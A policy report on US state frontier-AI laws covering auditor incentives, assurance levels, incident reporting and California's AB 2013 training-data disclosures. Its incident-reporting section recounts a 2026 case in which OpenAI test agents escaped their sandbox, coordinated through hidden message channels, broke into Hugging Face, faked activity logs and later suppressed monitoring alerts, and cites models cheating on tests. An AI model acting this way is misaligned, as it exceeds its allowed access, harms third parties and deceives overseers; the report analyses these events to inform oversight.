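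Concern for their reputations, the safeguard usually cited, does not always stop auditors from approving what they shouldn't. In the Transparency Coalition's article, Bruce Barcott notes that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm for the energy company Enron. Andersen approved Enron's books despite that risk, and the public learned of its failure because Enron collapsed. If an AI auditor overlooked a skipped test and no disaster followed, the evidence would stay in an unredacted report that few people could read.

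Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) measured the effect of such incentives in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, the researchers randomly assigned 233 to a different system. The rest continued to choose and pay their auditors.

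Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, so an auditor who invented a number might be caught. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

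Chance alone decided which plants got the new system, so the experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires, pays and checks them. But it can't show how much each change contributed. Under the ASSURE Act, the state would assign evaluators, so the company would lose its choice, as the plants did under random assignment. Assignment without repeat measurements might have achieved less in Gujarat, and the same might be true in California.

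The size of the effect in Gujarat probably does not carry over to AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit, but an Illinois auditor has no comparable limit for judging whether a company "substantially complied". Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, so the researchers could assign auditors at random. Only a few companies will need a frontier AI audit, and journalists and rival companies watch them far more closely than they watch plants in Gujarat.

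Some of those differences make the conflict worse. When there are only a few clients, losing one could put a specialist firm out of business. The plants had reason to respond to honest reports because the regulator received the readings and could shut a plant down. Illinois officials, by contrast, are entitled only to a redacted report.

The repeat check is the easiest part to borrow. If an auditor certified that a model got 62 of 100 questions about viruses right, a second team could run the same questions on the same version of the model and see whether the score was similar. A verifier could also compare SB 27's reports on computing resources with records from the data centres. A state could require such checks on a random sample of audits while still letting companies hire their own auditors. None of the three enacted laws does so.

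### Levels of assurance

An honest audit can still be shallow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now leads an institute that promotes such audits, so he has a stake in their adoption.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and has to take much of what the company provides on trust. Higher levels require deeper access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and has to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They think the two highest levels need further research.

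In a basic audit of the virus test, the auditor might read the test log and question the staff who ran it. A more thorough auditor would run the test again without the company's help. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the company had not supplied a weaker version of the model for the check or hidden a more capable one that it was using internally. Ruling out a hidden model is much harder, since the auditor would have to know everything the company is running.

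Embedded evaluators have a continuing presence, which is one feature of the higher levels. METR's work at Anthropic is still not near AAL-4, because Anthropic decides what METR's staff can see. Six people with broad access may well notice a careless breach of the rules, but a company that tried to hide a project from them would have a reasonable chance of succeeding.

Illinois could require auditors to state the level of each audit, so readers would know how thoroughly the auditor had checked before reporting substantial compliance. California's working groups could include these levels in the standards they identify under SB 813.

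But a high level would not make up for a weak test. Brundage and colleagues address this by defining an audit to include an evaluation of the company's practices against relevant standards, as well as a check of its claims. But experts have yet to agree on those standards for many of the most serious risks.

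## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face attack

Incident reports should reach officials within days, while they can still act on a danger, whereas auditors usually examine a company's conduct months later. The first major test of the reporting rules came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. An agent is software that uses an AI model and other tools to carry out a task with little human direction.

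### The attack and the warnings before it

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public models have, in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that were stuck found a way onto the internet to look for answers. They broke into Hugging Face in case the answers were there, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

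An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

OpenAI had set the agents up to work separately, but they found ways to leave each other messages and began to divide the work. Some reasoned that the attack was wrong and declined to join. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. The researchers found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than the one or two previously assumed. About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI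 agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Estimates of the attack's length differ, probably because they start at different points. In its investigation, METR put it at six days. Dubach, a commentator who reviewed Hugging Face's own report, says the first recorded action was on 9 July, the agents entered the company's main systems on 11 July and their access ended on 13 July. California's figure of roughly two and a half days fits the period from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's daily totals add up to 17,613 actions. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and the company found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or applications.

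| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message system, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke into its systems |
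| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore made the connection a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own.

### OpenAI's account and California's allegations

OpenAI accepts that the attack "should never have occurred" and that it should have acted sooner on some early signs. It says the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the agents' message system, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning for dangerous behaviour, but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke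 into Hugging Face.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks, misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests, and put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims.

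The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its own security team had discovered the activity, and added in August that it then notified Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both versions could be partly right if OpenAI's alert revealed something odd and Hugging Face's public announcement helped staff recognise what it was.

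The complaint's most important allegation for incident reporting is that OpenAI recently told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right, the company had left roughly two thirds of them undisclosed.

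### What developers have to report

Of the three states' reporting laws, only California's was in force in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 had a broader definition, which legislators replaced in March 2026.

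| Rules | What counts as a reportable incident |
|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control that causes death or injury; or deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | Critical harm, or demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of it from a model acting on its own, escaped or stolen weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use |
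| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |

The European entry combines the AI Act and the Code of Practice. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction with one of the listed consequences, and DLA Piper (2025) describes the Commission's draft guidance on the term. The Code sets a separate deadline for each kind of harm and includes cyberattacks among the breaches that its signatories report.

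| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Individual reports stay confidential; anonymised yearly report to the Legislature and Governor from 2027 |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | 72 hours from learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | None stated |
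| Amended RAISE Act | 72 hours, including for a reasonably suspected incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |

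The amended RAISE Act's shorter deadline is one of its few clear departures from California's law, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats it as significant. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York also requires a report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas California requires one only when an incident has definitely taken place. If a company reasonably believed on 1 March that an incident had occurred and confirmed it on 11 March, it would have to tell New York by 4 March and California by 26 March.

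The reports can be very short. SB 53, in the copy archived by AGORA, requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance, lists the same four items for New York. A developer that later learns more may amend its report to California but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

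### Applying SB 53's definition to the attack

Most of SB 53's definition clearly did not cover the attack. One clause covers unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, and another covers loss of control. Both require death or injury as a result. Nobody was hurt, so neither clause applied, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents.

The clause on catastrophic harm comes closer to applying. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and escaped their developer's control, and SB 53 lists both as dangerous conduct. But access to five customer datasets is far below the scale of harm the act requires, even though the act counts intangible property.

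The remaining clause, on deception, has three conditions to test. The deception must subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and involve a materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the attack in July, no public account had established whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A month later, METR's investigation provided some evidence that they had. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a much clearer example of deception than getting around a barrier.

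The attack also took place during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking. SB 53 excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, such as a test of whether agents would falsify logs. The exception therefore probably didn't apply, and this condition was met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it reports that the act expressly excludes this kind of test.

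Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to establish. The attack did limited financial damage, and much more would have to go wrong before agents like these caused a billion-dollar loss. But under the clause, the incident has to demonstrate a greater risk, so the harm need not have happened yet. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. After saying that, the company would find it awkward to argue that the attack demonstrated no material increase in risk.

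A cautious developer could reasonably have filed a report, but Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow testified 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their findings, so he may not have had the evidence of false logs.

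His conclusion was defensible, because a developer has to report under this clause only if every condition is met. But officials often can't tell whether a model has deceived its developer, or whether the risk has grown, until they have the developer's evidence. This is Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law. A report is supposed to give officials the information they need to judge an incident, but under SB 53 the company must first decide whether the incident is catastrophic or deceptive enough to report. If the company decides that it isn't, the state may never learn that reporting was in question.

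A later discovery may fit the deception clause better. According to the complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI said in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were subverting the developer's monitoring, apparently outside any test. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI reported this to the Office of Emergency Services, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law.

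### New York's earlier definition

Under the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law, as under SB 53, it would have been unclear whether the company had to report the attack. New York's earlier deadline would not have helped much, because a company that reasonably believes its agents have hacked someone still has to decide whether the hack meets the definition of a reportable incident.

The December 2025 version would have covered the attack more clearly because it did not require deception. It covered incidents in which either a model acted on its own, "other than at the request of a user", or technical controls critically failed, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The agents' escape fits both descriptions, though a company could still have argued about the degree of risk, as it could in California.

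Under that version, the deadline might also have passed long before the attack. The 72 hours began when a developer learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May. If those facts already showed an increased risk of critical harm, OpenAI would have had to report them by the start of June, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is doubtful, since one agent reaching the internet looks much less alarming than 700 agents attacking a company.

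SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined incidents in nearly the same words. This supports what State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local, that the bill would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the bill would have started work on mandatory audits earlier. The bill might not have prevented the attack, but California would have had a better chance of finding out about it from the company.

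### Why OpenAI notified the EU

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research institute. It probably did so because the Code of Practice, which it has signed, treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody dies and damage stays below a billion dollars. The attack fits that description well, since agents broke into another company and obtained administrator-level access and private data.

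The Code gives signatories five days to file a first report after they become aware that their model was involved. OpenAI made the link on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California requires much less follow-up.

A notification does not settle whether EU law required it, because a company in doubt may prefer to notify the AI Office, which has been able to impose large fines since August. The legal doubt over unreleased models also applies here, since the model that did most of the hacking was never on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which makes it harder to describe the attack as only an accident with a research prototype.

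The Code's coverage also has gaps. OpenAI agents spent two months exchanging messages through a dormant German-language wiki and made roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. OpenAI filed a report anyway, but the Commission would not disclose when it received the report. The timing matters because Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the takeover weeks before the company spoke publicly.

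### OpenAI's request and the state investigations

In August, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 after several breakouts. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement and that none of these events had triggered the law.

OpenAI has admitted that it was not running its best monitoring software on the tests in July, and the compulsory monitoring it proposed would address that failure. But only the company sees the results of its monitoring. Under SB 53's present definition of an incident, a developer could detect an agent breaking into another firm's network, stop it within minutes and decide that it had nothing to report. Legislators would also have to broaden that definition to keep the state informed. The ASSURE Act would extend incident reporting, but legislators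 have only just received the bill.

State law enforcement moved more quickly. By 4 August, 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the company to preserve all records of the attack. They suggested, based on "facts already in the public record", that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), citing what he called a complete lack of oversight. Bonta opened California's investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th.

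The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing that investigation. It says the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and blog posts, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state therefore knew roughly how many incidents there were but could not study what had gone wrong in each one.

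### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the foundation's for-profit arm, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The suit relies on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived people about its safety. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

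Neither the title page nor the introduction of the complaint mentions SB 53. The introduction presents OpenAI's alleged failure to follow its own policies as evidence that the company's assurances were misleading, not as a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. In principle, the state could rely on violations of other statutes, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices. But it doesn't need SB 53 for most of its case, because a misleading statement about test security can be actionable under the older law even if it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

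The remedies also differ from those in SB 53. The lawsuit asks for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. SB 53's maximum penalty is far higher, at $1 million. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants' penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of customers who saw a misleading statement. Bonta also wants binding orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. Such orders would affect the company far more than a $400,000 penalty.

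OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He said OpenAI would keep working with the Attorney General on practical safety standards for the whole industry.

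Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed breakouts, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards. His claim of transparency is only partly convincing. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, but if California's figures are right, it disclosed only a minority of its other incidents.

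### Near misses and internal use

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

- require reports of near misses;
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to trace agents to the company that runs them;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- encourage early and candid reports through trial safe harbors, which limit the legal consequences of reporting;
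- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, which they define as events that "did or could have caused harm". SB 53's reporting rules mostly cover only events that have caused harm.

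Aviation shows why reporting near misses is useful. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in accounts of mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and issues warnings.

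OpenAI's experience in May resembles the United flight. Staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission while the damage was still slight. Under a near-miss rule, a regulator could have learned of this and might have asked whether other agents were doing the same thing. The rule could also have prompted other developers to check their own tests. But it would have worked only if the team that saw the agents had passed the information on, and OpenAI admits that its leaders lacked this information when they dealt with the July outage. A near-miss rule would therefore also have to require companies to have someone collect near misses internally.

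The recommendation to cover training, evaluation and internal use is the easiest of the seven to defend. The Hugging Face attack came from a test, and most of it came from a model no customer could use. SB 53 already covers unreleased models in principle, and its report form includes a question about internal use. The bigger gap is in Europe, where companies could argue that the exemption for research applies. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to keep using models internally that are more capable than their public ones and have fewer safeguards. A rule that applied only from release would not cover that use.

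### The danger of too many reports

A broad definition of a near miss could bury the few important reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, warns that badly designed mechanisms may be "too broad to be actionable". Its members would have to write the reports, so they have an interest in narrow rules, but the problem is real. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If each attempt counted as a near miss, developers could file thousands of reports about agents that looked for an answer key and never left the test environment.

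NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year, which shows that a large number can be manageable. But NASA has decades of earlier reports for comparison and analysts who know the subject, while New York's AI office got its first full-time employee only in September.

The number of reports depends on where legislators set the threshold. They could require a prompt report whenever an agent enters a system it has no permission to use, disables monitoring or falsifies its logs. Attempts that fail inside the test environment could go into a periodic summary, with counts and a few examples. The late-May sighting and many of OpenAI's 80 losses of control would probably have qualified for prompt reports. Even a small office could read 80 reports from one company.

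Arnold and Llerena also suggest reducing the burden by letting a company that is still dealing with an attack send a brief notice at once and a full report after it has restored control. They want agencies to have the power to adjust the definition as they learn which events matter. For example, sandbox escapes may deserve individual reports now but only a yearly count once developers understand them well.

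### Independent investigations

Even a limited outside investigation revealed a lot about the July attack. METR and Redwood found hundreds of attackers where people had assumed one or two, and they documented the false logs. But OpenAI limited the investigation's scope. At its request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, the extent of its security failures, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. Mission Local reports that they could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. Calvin praised their report but noted that it hardly discussed the company's organisational failures.

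A regulator would most want to understand those failures. The researchers could explain how agents had persuaded each other to continue, but not why nobody at OpenAI acted on the warnings from May. The compulsory independent investigations that GovAI proposes would fill that gap if the investigators could choose their own questions. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the regulator, investigates accidents and decides what to examine. Its staff can look at the airline's training and management as well as the wreckage.

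GovAI's recommendation on data is meant to give investigators evidence. After an attack by AI agents, they need records of what each agent did and which model it was running, but the agents may have altered those records. A law could require developers to store logs where the agents can't reach them. Better tracing of agents would also help victims. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July.

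Compulsory investigations would be expensive, and few people have the skills to do them. Limiting them to cases where agents enter another organisation's systems, or nearly do so on a large scale, would keep the number manageable. GovAI's recommendation on fixing failures would give the investigations a practical use, since someone would have to check that the developer had made the changes.

### The legal risk of reporting

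OpenAI's experience may discourage other companies from being candid. It published an account of the attack on 21 July, and within two weeks 15 attorneys general were citing public facts against it. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and California then used that statement in its complaint. A lawyer advising another developer might conclude that any disclosure could become evidence in a lawsuit. As Arnold and Llerena observe, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

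SB 53 offers little protection against this risk. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services pass them to other state agencies and the federal government. Before sharing a report, the two offices must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The act doesn't bar anyone from using a report in an enforcement case.

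Companies also take a risk when they don't report an incident. California's case includes the claim that OpenAI concealed incidents, and outside researchers found the German wiki before the company had disclosed it. But if an agent escapes without causing visible damage, the company can still hope that nobody will find out. Regulators most need developers to report these near misses.

Aviation deals with this problem through a limited safe harbor. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a licence suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and it excludes pilots whom the regulator has found in violation during the previous five years.

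Under a similar rule for AI developers, OpenAI could have earned protection by promptly reporting what its staff saw in late May 2026. The July attack harmed another company, so it would count as an accident and get no protection. A state could still sue over misleading public statements, and Hugging Face could still seek compensation. Developers would therefore benefit only if they reported early, before the harm was done.

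The comparison has limits. NASA can hide a pilot's identity among thousands of others, but only a few companies run agents that could attack a platform like Hugging Face, so removing the developer's name would often do little to conceal who it was. A pilot who repeats a mistake also risks their own life, while an AI developer may save time and money by continuing a dangerous test. It could report each escape, receive immunity and keep running the test. GovAI recommends only a trial of safe harbors, and that trial could withhold protection from any developer that had already reported the same kind of failure and not fixed it.

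## Training-data disclosure under California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, to post a summary of their training data on their websites. Safety plans, audits and incident reports instead concern what a developer does about a model's dangers. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 three days before it took effect, and the case could limit what American states may make AI companies disclose.

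### Who must publish a summary

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, defines a developer as any person, company, or state or local agency that makes an AI system for members of the public or substantially modifies one. A substantial modification is a new version or update that materially changes how the system functions or performs, which can include fine-tuning. The act covers both free and paid systems.

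Suppose a cooking website with five employees fine-tunes a small, freely available model on 40,000 of its own recipes and offers the result to visitors as a chatbot. The website is far too small to have duties under SB 53, but if Californians can use the chatbot, AB 2013 requires it to post a training-data summary before the launch. The act is less clear about what the summary must describe. It refers first to data that the developer used "to train" the system, which suggests that the summary need only cover the recipes. It then refers to datasets used in the system's "development", which could include all the web pages that another company used to train the original model. The website might have no way of finding out what those pages were. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, advises companies that materially modify other firms' models to assess carefully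 whether the act covers them.

The act covers models released since the start of 2022, including those no longer in regular use, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A developer may therefore have to reconstruct what data it collected years before any law required it to keep track. It must also post documentation before each new release or substantial modification.

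Three kinds of system are exempt:

- those whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, such as a tool that only detects intruders on a network;
- those whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace;
- those developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity.

A company that sells the same chatbot to the Pentagon and the public must publish a summary of its training data. A hospital that builds a system only for its own medical staff does not have to, nor does a company that keeps a model in house, so OpenAI would not have needed a summary for the unreleased model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face.

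### The twelve topics

A summary must address at least twelve topics, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Topics |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Sources or owners; whether the developer bought or licensed the data; when it collected them; when it first used them |
| What the data contain | Number of data points; types of data points; whether any are under copyright, trademark or patent; whether they include personal information; whether they include aggregate consumer information |
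| What the developer did with them | How the datasets serve the system's purpose; whether it cleaned or changed them, and why; whether it used synthetic data |

Aggregate consumer information means data about groups of consumers with individual identities removed. The act does not define a data point. It might be a token of text, a photograph or a whole document, so two developers could count the same dataset very differently.

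Half of the topics begin with the word "whether". One is whether the datasets include any copyrighted data, and for nearly every large language model the answer is yes. A novelist can't learn from that answer whether her own book was used. She would learn more from the topic on the datasets' sources or owners, but only if the developer named them.

The act requires a "high-level summary" and lets developers give the number of data points in general ranges. Goodwin notes that California has not defined how much detail is enough. The state also has no official template, whereas the European Commission has one for the EU's public summary. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exception that lets companies redact trade secrets.

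### Enforcement without a penalty

The act doesn't say who enforces it or what happens to a developer that ignores it. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts it with other state AI laws that impose civil penalties.

The Attorney General would most likely enforce AB 2013 through the Unfair Competition Law, which he used against OpenAI in November. A violation could count as an unlawful business practice under that law. If a court treated missing summaries for ten models as ten violations, at up to $2,500 each, the company would owe at most $25,000, a negligible amount for a large developer. A court order to publish a proper summary would matter more. Private individuals can sue under the same law only if they lost money or property because of the violation, and someone who had only read an uninformative summary would struggle to prove that.

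California has given few signs of whether it will enforce AB 2013. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, wrote in January that the state had not yet enforced the law. When the judge in xAI's case asked the state for a further filing in February, xAI complained that the state had not properly said whether it planned any enforcement action, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026).

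### What the companies have posted

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted summaries by the deadline. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's public systems together in five short paragraphs. Anthropic's document is longer and addresses the topics one by one.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partner companies, material from users and human trainers, synthetic data | Web pages gathered by a crawler, data from commercial providers, material from users who agreed, synthetic data |
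| Number of data points | "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video | "billions of tokens" of text, images and multimedia |
| Copyright | Includes "data that may be protected by copyright" | "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights" |

Neither xAI nor OpenAI names any dataset in its training-data summary. xAI placed its summary on two pages of its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, the safety plan it published in December 2025. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project compared the two summaries with Anthropic's in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* He found all three about equally vague, though he thought Anthropic's might be the best.

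Describing a dataset's size only as "trillions of tokens" reveals little about how much computation went into training the model. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), a model with 200 billion parameters takes 2.4×10^24 operations to train on 2 trillion tokens and 2.4×10^26 on 200 trillion. Both datasets fit the description, but the first model would fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the second would be above the American threshold for a frontier model.

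Anthropic's "billions" is even less useful. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and Johnston estimates that "billions" understates Anthropic's training data by four to six orders of magnitude. The word may be literally true, since 15 trillion is 15,000 billion, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it at face value.

Johnston argues that Anthropic's document fails to meet the act's minimum requirements. It refers readers to each model's system card for the dates of collection, but he found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. He also found no dates of first use. OpenAI at least wrote that it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. Anthropic wrote that its data may include aggregate consumer information to the extent that its sources do, which is true of any dataset.

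An AI-detection tool classified Anthropic's whole document as machine-written, and Johnston takes this as a sign of carelessness. He puts the probability that the tool is right at about 99.99%, because its maker claims that it wrongly flags only one human text in 10,000. But that probability also depends on what share of such documents people write themselves, which he doesn't consider. His stronger evidence is the missing answers, which matter regardless of who or what wrote the document.

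#### What three readers could learn

A novelist who suspects that OpenAI used her book can learn little from its disclosure, which states that the training data may be protected by copyright. Anthropic's summary discloses that the company crawls the web, so she could try to block its crawler from her site, but that would not affect copies it already has. She would have learned far more from the lawsuits against Anthropic. Johnston points out that these revealed downloads of pirated books, and that in 2024 Anthropic hired someone to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning. Anthropic's summary mentions neither, although the company might argue that scanned books count as data from commercial providers.

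OpenAI gives consumers more practical information, explaining that they can opt out of having their content used for training and can ask the company to remove some personal information from ChatGPT's answers. But someone choosing a chatbot for medical questions can't tell from OpenAI's summary whether the company trained its models on medical journals.

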